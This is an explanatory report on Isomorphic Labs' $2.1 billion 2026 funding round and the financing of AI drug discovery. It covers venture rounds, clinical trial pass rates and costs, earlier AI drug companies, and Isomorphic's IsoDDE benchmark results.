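# Isomorphic Labs' $2.1 billion Series B and the 2026 boom in AI drug discovery financing

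## Background: how private drug companies are funded and how drugs are tested

On May 12, 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that it had raised $2.1 billion from investors. The London company grew out of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, in 2021. It designs drugs with successors of AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. The only private biotechnology company that had raised more in a single round was Altos Labs, which started with $3 billion in January 2022. Isomorphic had not yet named a drug it planned to test in people, whereas most investors that year were backing companies with drugs well advanced in trials, according to BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026).

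### Rounds, shares and valuations

A young drug company usually has no medicine to sell for ten years or more, and banks rarely lend against unproven drugs. It pays for its research by selling new shares in stages called rounds, often starting with a small seed round, followed by Series A, B, C and so on. The buyers are mostly venture capital funds, which recover their money only if the company later lists on a stock exchange or a larger firm buys it. The letters show the order of the rounds but little about a company's age or progress. Ben Zercher of the data firm PitchBook told BioSpace that many of the very large Series A and B rounds go to companies at least five years old, some of which already have drugs in trials. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) called the May round Isomorphic's second round of outside capital. Outside capital here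 means money from announced investment rounds, not Alphabet's earlier spending on its subsidiary. Alphabet also bought shares in the May round.

Each funding round sets a price for the company, which may be lower than the price in the previous round. Suppose a firm has 40 million shares and agrees with new investors on $10 a share. The existing firm is then worth $400 million on paper, which is its pre-money valuation. The investors buy 10 million new shares for $100 million. The firm now has 50 million shares and an extra $100 million in cash, so its post-money valuation is $500 million and the new investors own a fifth of it. Press reports often give a valuation without specifying which kind it is. This matters because $100 million buys a fifth of a firm at a post-money valuation of $500 million, but only a sixth at a *pre-money* valuation of $500 million. The post-money valuation applies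 the price of the new shares to all the older ones, although new shares usually carry rights that the older ones lack, such as first claim on the proceeds if someone buys the firm.

Most rounds are far smaller than Isomorphic's. J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) counted 235 rounds worldwide in the first half of 2026. About half raised less than $50 million, and 44 were megarounds of $100 million or more. The median round was $22 million for companies still working on discovery or on a platform (a technology meant to yield many drugs), $29 million for those testing a drug in animals, and $73 million for those in the last phase of human trials. The count apparently excludes Isomorphic's round, since the report's second-quarter total for all European rounds is only $1.5 billion. Including it would barely change the medians but would raise the half-year total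 of $16.3 billion by about an eighth.

Rounds are modest because investors usually fund a company one step at a time. They provide enough cash to reach the next result that would change the company's value, then decide whether to invest more. If the drug fails, they lose only what they have invested so far. Investors in a $2.1 billion round, about 95 times the median for a platform company, give up much of that protection.

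### From target to approval

Drug development normally starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity the developers believe drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then repeatedly alter that molecule until it binds tightly, does not affect other proteins, lasts long enough in the body and does no serious harm at a useful dose. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in 2026, Isomorphic Labs said the industry takes six years on average to choose a target and find a candidate. The company then tests the candidate in cells and animals, mainly for toxicity, before asking a regulator for permission to test it in people. In the United States, it does this by filing an Investigational New Drug application. Everything before the first human dose is called preclinical.

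In Phase 1, a few dozen people, traditionally healthy volunteers, take the drug while doctors raise the dose and watch for harm. In Phase 2, patients with the disease take it, and the company gets its first serious evidence of benefit. Phase 3 repeats the test on hundreds or thousands of patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. If the drug still shows a benefit, the company applies for approval. Few drugs get that far. The US regulator, the FDA, approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007.

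The table combines two sources. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of each stage using trial contracts and records from 2000 to 2018. The pass rates come from the more recent *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which covers 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Months until the next stage starts | People per trial | Cash cost of the stage, $ million (2018) | Pass rate, Sertkaya and colleagues | Pass rate, Chancellor |
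|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 31 | none | 12 | 68% | not covered |
| Phase 1 | 17 | 51 | 7 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | 235 | 21 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 630 | 89 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16 | none | 3 | 88% | 92% |

The months add up to a little over seven years from the start of Phase 1 to approval, but recent figures are higher. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written for Applied Clinical Trials by an executive of IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, reports that clinical development took ten years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9, and that the idle time between one trial and the next grew by three months.

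Chancellor's four pass rates multiply to a 6.7% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 will reach the market (0.473 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.918). The familiar "one in ten" comes from an earlier edition of the same analysis, which found 10.4% in 2014. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, followed 2,092 drugs at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022 and found an average of 14.3%, with individual companies between 8% and 23%. Much of the gap arises because Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count each drug once. If a drug fails in four cancers and succeeds in a fifth, Chancellor counts one success in five, and Schuhmacher and colleagues count one success. One in ten is a reasonable round number between the two estimates, but the success rate depends as much on the disease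 as on the method. Isomorphic says it works mainly on cancer and immunology, for which Chancellor's rates are 4.7% and 9.3%.

A "pass" also depends on the company's judgment, because it means only that the company chose to continue testing the drug. Chancellor reports that the Phase 1 pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, largely because companies began to enroll patients in Phase 1, look for early signs of benefit and drop weak drugs sooner. A high Phase 1 pass rate can therefore reflect either good drugs or a company's willingness to continue with weak ones.

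Failures also account for most of the cash cost of developing a drug. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that one successful drug costs $173 million in cash, including studies after approval. To account for failures, they divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering that stage will reach the market. Preclinical work costs about $12 million per candidate, but only 8.5% of candidates reach the market, so preclinical spending comes to about $139 million per approved drug. Doing this for every stage raises the total to $516 million. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, at 11% a year, brings it to $879 million, or $1.2 billion for cancer drugs. Preclinical work makes up 7% of the $173 million, 27% of the $516 million and 40% of the $879 million, which is a good part of the financial case for using AI at that stage. These shares are uncertain,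 however, because the researchers inferred preclinical costs from a ratio in an older study instead of observing them directly.

Other estimates are higher. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, by Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues at the research institute RAND (2025), examined 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. It estimated a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion, including the costs of failures and capital. Excluding two of the 38 drugs lowers the mean by a quarter. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that the largest companies spent $2.67 billion per late-stage drug in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. Isomorphic's May round would pay for about four approved drugs at Sertkaya and colleagues' $516 million, the lowest of these estimates, and less than one at Deloitte's.

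### Where AI design can act

AI design most directly affects the search for a molecule. If a model predicts well how a molecule will sit in its target and how tightly it will bind, chemists can discard bad candidates before making them and try many more variants on the computer than they could in the laboratory. The industry mostly uses AI this way. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at AI-assisted drugs in trials at smaller companies and found that the companies had most often used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew, and less often to find the target.

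Isomorphic told the parliamentary committee that AI can shorten the six-year search for targets and drug candidates to months. This is the company's forecast about its own product. Even if it is right, the drugs would still need human trials, which currently take eight to ten years.

A molecule may block its target protein perfectly and still not help patients, because the protein plays no important part in the disease. Companies mostly find this out in Phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer research, makes a similar distinction. It says that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule's properties, while Phase 2 tests the idea about the target, and that AI has not yet done much to reduce the risk of failure in Phase 2. The two overlap somewhat, since a molecule with fewer side effects can be given at a higher dose, which allows a fairer test of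 the idea. If every drug passed Phase 1, and the additional drugs did as well in later stages as those that pass today, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 14%. The assumption about later stages is generous, given how many weak drugs companies now stop in Phase 1. Doubling the Phase 2 pass rate, with the other rates unchanged, would raise the chance of approval by almost as much.

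AI may yet help researchers choose targets. In its evidence to the committee, Isomorphic cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Minikel, Painter and colleagues, which reported that drugs supported by human genetic evidence are over two and a half times as likely to succeed in trials. Machine learning is well suited to finding such evidence in large collections of patient data, and Isomorphic was asking the government for better access to those data. The bottleneck in choosing targets is knowledge of human biology, which a model of molecular shapes does not supply by itself.

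The length of a trial is harder still to change. A trial that checks whether patients are alive or free of symptoms after two years takes two years, plus the time to recruit them. Companies use AI to find suitable patients and to prepare the next trial earlier, but Roland sees no effect so far on the overall speed of development. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* suggests that AI has probably increased the cost per drug up to now.

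### Upfront and milestone payments

Besides selling shares, a drug company can raise money by selling rights to a larger partner. The partner pays for a license to a drug, or for the discovery of new drugs against targets it chooses. It makes an upfront payment on signing and promises milestone payments if the drug enters trials, wins approval or reaches a certain level of sales. Often it also pays a royalty on sales. The press release then gives the total of the upfront payment and every possible milestone. A deal with $50 million upfront and $950 million in milestones is called a "$1 billion deal", though the partner may never pay more than the first $50 million.

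Upfront payments are a small part of deal value across the industry. J.P. Morgan (2026) put the announced value of biopharma licensing deals in the first three quarters of the year at $221.1 billion, of which 6%, or roughly $13 billion, was upfront cash. Announced totals and upfront payments can move in opposite directions. In the spring, BioSpace's *Obesity's explosive growth continues as Q1 deals exceed total 2025 value* (2026) reported that obesity and diabetes deals had reached $22 billion in three months, more than in all of 2025, but warned that much of the money might never be paid. J.P. Morgan counted $1.3 billion in upfront cash and equity from such deals in the first half of 2026, against $2.9 billion in 2025.

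The base rates allow a rough estimate of what a promised milestone payment is worth. For example, a company might be promised $500 million on the approval of a drug that is just starting preclinical tests. At Sertkaya and colleagues' 8.5% chance of success, that promise is worth about $42 million on average. The payment is also about ten years away, and discounting it at their 11% cost of capital reduces its value to about $15 million today.

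Partners pay a larger share of the price in upfront cash once a drug has evidence from human trials. J.P. Morgan examined cancer deals that large drug companies signed between 2024 and mid-2026. At the discovery stage, the median upfront payment was $51 million and the median headline value was $1.0 billion. For drugs in Phase 3, the medians were $700 million and $1.9 billion.

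## 2021 to 2025: the first AI drug companies and Isomorphic's first outside money

Investors normally pay more for a drug company as its drugs get through human trials. In 2021 they made an exception for companies that used AI to look for drugs. Exscientia, BenevolentAI and Recursion all listed on a stock exchange that year or agreed to, though none had an approved drug. People who bought the shares were betting that the companies' software could find good molecules faster and more cheaply than chemists could. If it did, it would keep producing new drugs for decades, and the failure of any one drug would matter little.

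### Three listings and their aftermath

The three companies used AI at different points in drug discovery. Exscientia, in Oxford, mainly used it to design molecules, as Isomorphic does now. BenevolentAI, in London, used it to search scientific papers and medical data for new targets. Recursion, in Salt Lake City, photographed enormous numbers of cells and used machine learning to detect how a gene or a drug had changed them.

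Exscientia listed on Nasdaq at the start of October 2021. It increased the number of shares on offer and still sold them at $22, the top of its price range. Including a private sale at the same price to the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and the Gates Foundation, Exscientia raised $510.4 million. SoftBank bought $125 million of the shares, according to Global Venturing, which also reported that the price closed at $27.10 on the first day. That made the company worth more than $3.2 billion. Pharmaphorum's *AI specialist Exscientia raises $510m in upsized IPO, placing* described the company's AI engine as "still largely unproven".

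Less than three years later Exscientia sold itself for about a fifth of that value. It had first cut its pipeline to four active drug candidates around the end of 2023, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. In February 2024 the board fired the founder and chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, over relationships with two employees that it judged inappropriate. The company laid off a quarter of its staff that year, according to Sifted's *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs poaches talent from embattled AI rivals* (2025). On August 8, 2024 it agreed to merge with Recursion in a deal that Reuters valued at $688 million. Exscientia had raised more than $600 million from investors before its listing and $510 million at the listing, for a total of over $1.1 billion.

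Exscientia's shareholders received Recursion shares instead of cash. World Pharmaceuticals reported an exchange rate of 0.7729 of a Recursion share for each Exscientia share, which left Exscientia's shareholders with about 26% of the combined company. If 26% was worth $688 million, the two companies together were worth about $2.6 billion, less than Exscientia alone at the end of its first day of trading. The merger closed on November 20, 2024, and Exscientia's shares stopped trading on Nasdaq.

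BenevolentAI raised more than $300 million as a private company. In 2021 it agreed to go public by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises cash on an exchange and then looks for a business to buy. Its shares began trading in Amsterdam in 2022. After a drug candidate failed in a trial in 2023, BenevolentAI dropped other programs and laid off staff in several rounds. By then its share price had collapsed, according to Sifted. The company left the Amsterdam exchange in early 2025.

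Recursion survived as an independent company. It had listed on Nasdaq in April 2021 at $18 a share, raising over $430 million. When it announced the merger, Recursion (2024) reported that the two companies held about $850 million in cash and expected to save more than $100 million a year by combining. In its second-quarter results, published the same day, Recursion (2024) said the merged company would report about ten trial results within 18 months. It also recorded a $30 million payment from the Swiss drug maker Roche and its subsidiary Genentech for a "phenomap", a map of how cells respond to changes in their genes. A partner was evidently willing to pay for the platform's output, but $30 million was small compared with the cost of running trials. When the merger closed, Recursion (2024) reported more than ten clinical and preclinical programs. It dropped several of them in May 2025 and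 laid off about a fifth of its staff in June.

These histories are weaker evidence against AI drug design than they may seem. Rising interest rates after 2021 pushed down the shares of young biotech companies of every kind, and Hopkins's dismissal has no bearing on whether software can design a molecule. The companies also had respectable customers, such as Exscientia's partners GSK and Sanofi. But none of the three had a drug that had proved effective in a large trial. Investors accepted the platform as a substitute for that proof until money became scarce, then valued the companies much more like other biotechs with early drugs and large costs.

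### Isomorphic inside Alphabet

Isomorphic dates from the same boom. Its UK company was incorporated on February 24, 2021, according to the company-data site Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*. Alphabet announced the venture on November 4 (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*, Fortune), about five weeks after Exscientia's first day on Nasdaq.

The scientific case for the company rested on AlphaFold 2. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Biologists had been trying for 50 years to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone when DeepMind showed in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could do so for many proteins, often to within about the width of an atom.

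Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became Isomorphic's chief executive while continuing to run DeepMind. In the founding statement from Isomorphic Labs (2021), he suggested that biology might be too messy for neat equations but well suited to AI. The company's name refers to this idea, since an isomorphism is a mapping between two things with the same structure, in this case biology and information science. Hassabis called AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, a "first proof point", but the statement offered no evidence yet about drugs.

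Colin Murdoch, later Isomorphic's president, told Sifted why DeepMind set up a separate company instead of keeping the work in-house, and Pratty (2026) recounts his reasons in *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*. Drug design needs chemists, pharmacologists and biologists, and DeepMind, with its machine learning researchers and engineers, had no career ladder for those scientists. A separate company could also have a clearer mission and its own culture.

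Isomorphic could also sell shares to outsiders, but for more than three years it did not need to. Its UK accounts show that Alphabet built it up gradually. A Spanish government database, startups.one.gob.es' *Isomorphic Labs*, gives an estimated loss of £2.4 million for 2021. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) gives the later figures. The loss grew from £17 million in 2022 to £60 million in 2023, as research spending rose from £12 million to £49 million and the staff grew from 43 to 71. The company had no turnover in 2023. In August 2024 its immediate parent, an American holding company owned by Alphabet, bought £182 million of new shares, worth about $235 million at the time.

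By the end of 2024 Isomorphic had 125 employees and net assets of £122.6 million, according to Endole. Net assets rose by £110 million in 2024 after Alphabet put in £182 million, so a rough estimate of the company's loss for the year is £72 million. The actual loss could differ considerably because of share-based pay and other accounting items.

Isomorphic was therefore still small when its rivals got into trouble, and it had no share price to defend. It also gained from their difficulties by hiring their staff. Using data from Live Data Technologies, Sifted counted 12 researchers and engineers whom Isomorphic had hired from BenevolentAI since the start of 2023, and seven from Exscientia, a noticeable number for a company of 125 people. Some of Isomorphic's staff had therefore already tried to find drugs with AI at companies where the effort had disappointed investors.

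### Lilly, Novartis and AlphaFold 3

Isomorphic announced its first two partnerships on January 7, 2024, one with Eli Lilly (Isomorphic Labs, 2024) and one with Novartis (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). Both covered research on small molecules, the kind of drug that usually comes as a pill, and that research had yet to produce a drug. The table gives the terms from the two announcements.

| | Eli Lilly | Novartis |
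|---|---|---|
| Targets | "multiple" | three, undisclosed |
| Upfront payment | $45 million | $37.5 million |
| Milestone payments, at most | $1.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Royalties on net sales | up to low double digits (%) | mid-single to low double digits (%) |
| Research costs | no contribution announced | Novartis pays some |
| Upfront payment as a share of upfront plus milestones | 2.6% | 3.0% |

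Press reports described the two deals as worth nearly $3 billion. Only $82.5 million (about £65 million) was guaranteed, roughly one year's losses at the 2023 rate. The upfront payments were 2.6% and 3.0% of the deals' headline values, which is low even for early research. In J.P. Morgan's sample of discovery-stage cancer deals, the median upfront payment was about 5% of the median headline value. The comparison is loose because the sample runs to mid-2026 and Isomorphic's deals each cover several targets, but it doesn't suggest that Lilly or Novartis paid extra cash for the AlphaFold name. Novartis paid $12.5 million per target upfront and could owe up to $400 million more for each, on average.

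Both announcements refer to a "next generation" AlphaFold that, unlike the public AlphaFold 2, also handled small molecules and nucleic acids such as DNA. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic released this model as AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of a protein, and chemists then needed other methods to work out how a drug might fit into it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of the protein and the drug molecule bound together, which chemists can use to judge which part of the molecule to change. The structure alone does not show how tightly the molecule binds or whether it is safe to take.

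Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that October for protein structure prediction. Earlier that year, he had told the Financial Times that he hoped to cut the average discovery stage from five years to two, Sifted reported.

On February 18, 2025, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that it and Novartis would add up to three research programs to their collaboration on the same financial terms, and credited the progress made in the first year. The extension is better evidence than the first deal because Novartis had by then seen a year of results that outsiders had not. But it is still one customer's judgment of early research, and Novartis was not relying on Isomorphic alone. It also had AI deals with Microsoft and with Generate:Biomedicines, an American company that designs proteins. A month before the extension, Novartis's head of biomedical research, Fiona Marshall, discussed the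 excitement that surrounds any new technology with BioPharma Dive and said, "We're in the AI peak at the moment."

### The $600 million round

On March 31, 2025, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that it had raised its first outside capital, $600 million in a round led by Thrive Capital. Thrive is a New York venture firm that had also backed OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, took part, and Alphabet itself put in more money.

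Isomorphic announced the round on March 31, 2025. BioPharma Dive and Sifted covered it at once, and Endole lists an issue of new shares by the UK company on the same day. Most accounts agree on the date, but Pratty, writing a year later, mistakenly places the round in May 2025.

The $600 million round was worth about £465 million at the time, equal to more than six years of losses at the estimated 2024 rate. Isomorphic planned to spend it on improving its AI models, hiring, and taking its own drugs into human trials. Hassabis had said that January that he hoped to start the first trial by the end of 2025, but the company missed that date.

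Alphabet could easily have paid the whole amount itself. Hassabis's stated reason for bringing in Thrive was the investors' expertise in AI and the life sciences. An outside lead investor also has to agree on a price for the shares, which a parent company funding its own subsidiary does not. However, GZERO Media's *Meet Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff that aims to cure you* noted that the company had not disclosed a valuation, and the announcement did not include the amount each investor contributed. Two of the three named investors belonged to the Alphabet group, so the round is evidence that one outside firm was willing to make a large investment, but only weak evidence of wider investor interest.

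The investors presented Isomorphic as an exception. Krishna Yeshwant, a managing partner at GV, said in the announcement that few companies in the past decade had realized the full potential of AI in drug discovery. Joshua Kushner, Thrive's founder, said that his firm looked for "category-defining" companies and that Isomorphic had earned "a rare position". Both firms had an interest in praising a company they had just invested in, and GV is also its sister company. But their case for investing did not depend on the rest of the field recovering. Someone who thought that Exscientia and BenevolentAI had failed because their models were too weak could see that as a reason to back the company with better models.

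That reasoning fits Exscientia better than BenevolentAI, which used AI mainly to choose targets. Isomorphic would also have to choose targets for its own drugs.

### Venture money for AI drug start-ups

Isomorphic's $600 million was far more than AI drug companies usually raised in a single deal. *Trends in Venture Capital Investment in AI-Driven Biopharmaceutical Startups* (Bazaz, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,269 venture deals worldwide from 2010 to 2024, using PitchBook data and adjusting all sums for inflation. It counted a company as AI-related if PitchBook's description of its business focus mentioned AI, and 1,679 deals, or 5.9%, involved such companies. The largest group, with 639 deals, was companies using computational or experimental platforms to find their own drugs. The median deal in that group was $9 million, and three-quarters of the deals were for $30 million or less.

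Investment in AI companies rose about 54-fold, from $77 million in 2010 to $4.1 billion in 2024, while investment in other biopharmaceutical start-ups grew about fivefold, to $36.2 billion. The AI companies' share of the total rose from about 1% to about 10%. A few very large rounds can produce much of such an increase. Xaira, an American AI drug company that started with over $1 billion in 2024, could by itself account for about a quarter of that year's AI total.

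Bazaz and colleagues stress the growth of companies that make discovery tools for others to use, whose share of AI investment rose from 0.25% to 22%. The 2010 starting point is too small to support much of a trend. Investment in AI discovery tools that year was $190,000, the same as the median deal, so there was probably only one deal. The $906 million that tool makers raised in 2024 is more informative. Over the whole period, they also made up a far larger share of AI companies than of other companies. Many investors were evidently backing firms that would sell software or equipment to drug makers and leave the trials to them.

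The researchers acknowledge that the method includes companies that mention AI mainly for marketing and misses those that use AI without advertising it. It also leaves out money raised outside venture deals, such as Alphabet's funding of Isomorphic up to 2024. The study would therefore have had no venture round to count for one of the world's best-funded AI drug companies.

The overall market then got worse. S&P Global (2026) counted 237 venture rounds for US biotechnology companies in 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. The number of rounds fell 25% from 2024 and their value fell 8%, both to the lowest level since at least 2021. Rathanesh Ramasundram of the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan blamed worries about drug-price reforms, the reorganization of regulatory agencies, and pressure on the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the country's basic medical research.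 Aishvarya Agrawal of YCP, another consulting firm, pointed to high interest rates and a weak market for new listings.

The number of rounds fell much faster than the total raised, so the average round grew from about $46 million to $56 million. The median rose only 7%, to $33.5 million, which suggests the largest rounds gained most. Agrawal said investors were concentrating on drugs in Phase 2. The year's two largest US rounds went to companies with drugs at that stage. Kailera Therapeutics, which raised $600 million, finished Phase 2 trials of an obesity pill in China in February 2026, and Eikon Therapeutics, which raised $400 million, had a cancer drug in Phase 2.

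The downturn appears to have hurt AI companies less than others. Agrawal estimated that biotech start-ups using AI were raising $80 million to $90 million on average, against $40 million to $50 million for others, and at twice the valuation. These are one consultant's estimates, and a few very large rounds can raise the average even if the typical company raises no more. Isomorphic's $600 million round was as large as Kailera's, although none of Isomorphic's drugs had entered a human trial. S&P Global's count excludes the round because Isomorphic is British.

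## January to April 2026: the drug design engine that investors were shown

Exscientia, BenevolentAI and Recursion had asked investors to fund a platform before its drugs had been shown to work, and Isomorphic was about to do the same on a larger scale. The public evidence for Isomorphic's platform grew in early 2026. A third large drug maker became a partner in January, and in February the company published test results for the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), the private set of AI models its chemists use to design drugs. Investors considering a very large round can usually ask for confidential results too, so they may have known much more than the public did.

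### The Johnson & Johnson collaboration

On January 20, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with Johnson & Johnson on several unnamed targets. Isomorphic makes the predictions and designs the molecules on a computer. Johnson & Johnson tests them in the laboratory and takes over the programs that advance. The arrangement suits a company with strong models and no experience of running trials. It also has the designs tested by chemists who have no reason to overstate their quality, although Johnson & Johnson does not have to publish the results.

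Lilly and Novartis had mainly wanted small molecules, pharmaphorum pointed out in *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt*. The new deal also covers biologics (large drugs such as antibodies). Isomorphic said its engine could design biologics, peptides (short chains of amino acids) and molecular glues (small molecules that make two proteins stick together).

Isomorphic had published the upfront and milestone payments for its Lilly and Novartis deals, but it didn't disclose any here, so outsiders can't tell whether the price of its work had risen since 2024. A higher price would have suggested that two years of partnered research had gone well.

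### Four tests of the engine

Isomorphic published its results on February 10 in a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). The table gives the main figures from Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Boltz-2 is an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, P2Rank is an open program for finding pockets, and FEP+ is a physics-based method.

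| Task | Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of protein and molecule | Runs N' Poses, hardest cases | correct predictions | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| | FoldBench | correct predictions | 76.0% | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| Strength of binding | FEP+ 4 | correlation with experiment | 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
| | OpenFE | correlation with experiment | 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| | CASP16 | correlation with experiment | 0.75 | next best: 0.65 |
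| Binding pockets | all pockets | precision–recall area | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| | hidden pockets only | precision–recall area | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |
| Antibodies | 334 new complexes | high-quality predictions | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| | the same complexes | H3 loop within 2 ångströms | 70% | AlphaFold 3: 58%; Boltz-2: 43% |
| | FoldBench | correct predictions | 75.6% | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |

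The model takes a protein's amino acid sequence and a small molecule's chemical structure, and predicts where the atoms of both will lie when the two bind. Researchers compare the prediction with a structure from experiments. They usually require the molecule's atoms to be, on average, within about 2 ångströms (a little more than the length of one chemical bond) of their measured positions.

Škrinjar and colleagues designed Runs N' Poses in 2025 to test whether such models had learned general rules or memorized their training examples. The benchmark groups cases by their similarity to structures the models could have trained on. Isomorphic's claim to have more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy refers to the least familiar group, with a similarity of 20% or less. IsoDDE got half of those cases right and AlphaFold 3 got fewer than a quarter. On FoldBench, a broader test, the improvement was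 11 percentage points. The least familiar cases still matter most to Isomorphic, because it wants to work on targets on which other chemists have failed.

One of the successes involved NKG2D, a protein found on immune cells. Two copies of it join together, and a drug-like molecule can bind in a pocket between them that opens only when the molecule is there. Isomorphic Labs (2026) showed that IsoDDE placed the molecule correctly where AlphaFold 3 failed. A model that had learned only to find holes in a rigid protein would have missed this pocket.

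To choose between two versions of a molecule, a chemist needs an estimate of how strongly each one binds to the target protein. The established way to calculate this is free energy perturbation (FEP), in which a computer simulates the moving atoms while gradually turning one molecule into the other, and works out how the binding energy changes. FEP takes a lot of computing and normally starts from an experimental structure of the protein, which IsoDDE doesn't need.

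The measure here is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured binding strength, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. With a correlation of r, the scatter around the best line is √(1 − r²) times the original spread. On FEP+ 4, that leaves about 53% of the spread for IsoDDE and 63% for the physics-based method. On OpenFE the figures are 68% and 69%, which is practically a tie. Isomorphic can fairly say that it matched the physics-based method, and beat it on one set that apparently covers only four proteins. Overestimating every molecule's binding by the same amount would not change the correlation, though this error hardly matters to a chemist who only wants to rank the molecules.

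CASP16 was a 2024 contest in which research groups submitted predictions before seeing the answers. Isomorphic presumably ran IsoDDE on the same problems afterward. If so, its score of 0.75 is a weaker result than the same score would have been in the contest.

The model also predicts where a drug could attach to a protein. It receives only the protein's sequence and ranks the amino acids by how likely each is to touch a drug. Precision is the share of selected amino acids that do touch a drug, and recall is the share of all drug-touching amino acids that the model has selected. The area under the precision–recall curve is roughly the average precision as the model selects more amino acids. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores the fraction of amino acids that lie in pockets, which is usually small.

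IsoDDE's score of 0.75 is a large improvement on P2Rank's 0.51. For cryptic pockets, which are closed until a molecule binds, IsoDDE scored only 0.17, so on average about one in six of its selections was right. Isomorphic said IsoDDE's pocket finding approached the performance of fragment soaking, in which researchers soak a protein crystal in tiny molecules and see where they stick. The 0.17 score does not support this for cryptic pockets, though the claim may be true of ordinary ones.

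The company's main example was nevertheless a hidden pocket on cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark damaged or misfolded proteins for destruction. Thalidomide and related drugs attach to a different pocket, and for about 15 years researchers believed this was the main way to target cereblon with a drug. Dippon and colleagues (2026) then discovered the hidden pocket by experiment. It is away from the first pocket and stays closed until a molecule binds.

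Isomorphic gave IsoDDE the sequence of cereblon but no information about any drug, and the engine identified both pockets. The researchers then specified lenalidomide, a relative of thalidomide, for the old pocket and SB-405483 for the new one. IsoDDE placed them within 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms of their experimental positions, well below the usual limit of 2.

This is an impressive match, but Isomorphic knew about the second pocket when it chose the example. A single success also can't show how often the engine predicts pockets that do not exist. Structures of lenalidomide bound to cereblon have been public since 2014, so placing that molecule tested little that was new. Isomorphic would have been more convincing if it had named a pocket that nobody had seen and let another laboratory look for it.

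Antibodies are proteins that attach to another molecule, the antigen, through a set of flexible loops. Researchers score predictions of how the two fit together with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1, and call anything above 0.8 high quality. Isomorphic tested 334 antibody-antigen complexes unlike those in the training data. IsoDDE reached high quality in 39% of them, 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and about 20 times as often as Boltz-2, the latter mainly because Boltz-2 almost never did. The gap with Boltz-2 was smaller on the H3 loop, the most variable part of an antibody and the hardest to predict, where IsoDDE was right in 70% of cases and Boltz-2 in 43%.

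More computing made the predictions considerably better. When Isomorphic ran the engine from 1,000 random starting points for each complex, the share of high-quality predictions rose from 39% to 59%, and accuracy on the H3 loop rose from 70% to 84%. A company with enough processors can therefore get better predictions from the same model. These results also matter for the Johnson & Johnson deal, because an engine limited to small molecules would have been of little use for its biologics.

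### What Isomorphic withheld

DeepMind had described AlphaFold 2 in detail and released its code, but put more restrictions on AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic released neither code nor a usable model for IsoDDE, and disclosed little about its design, training or data. According to Endpoints News, it was unclear which models made up the engine. Michael Schaarschmidt, the company's director of machine learning, told Endpoints that the gains came from many small improvements and some major changes to the architecture, but did not say what they were.

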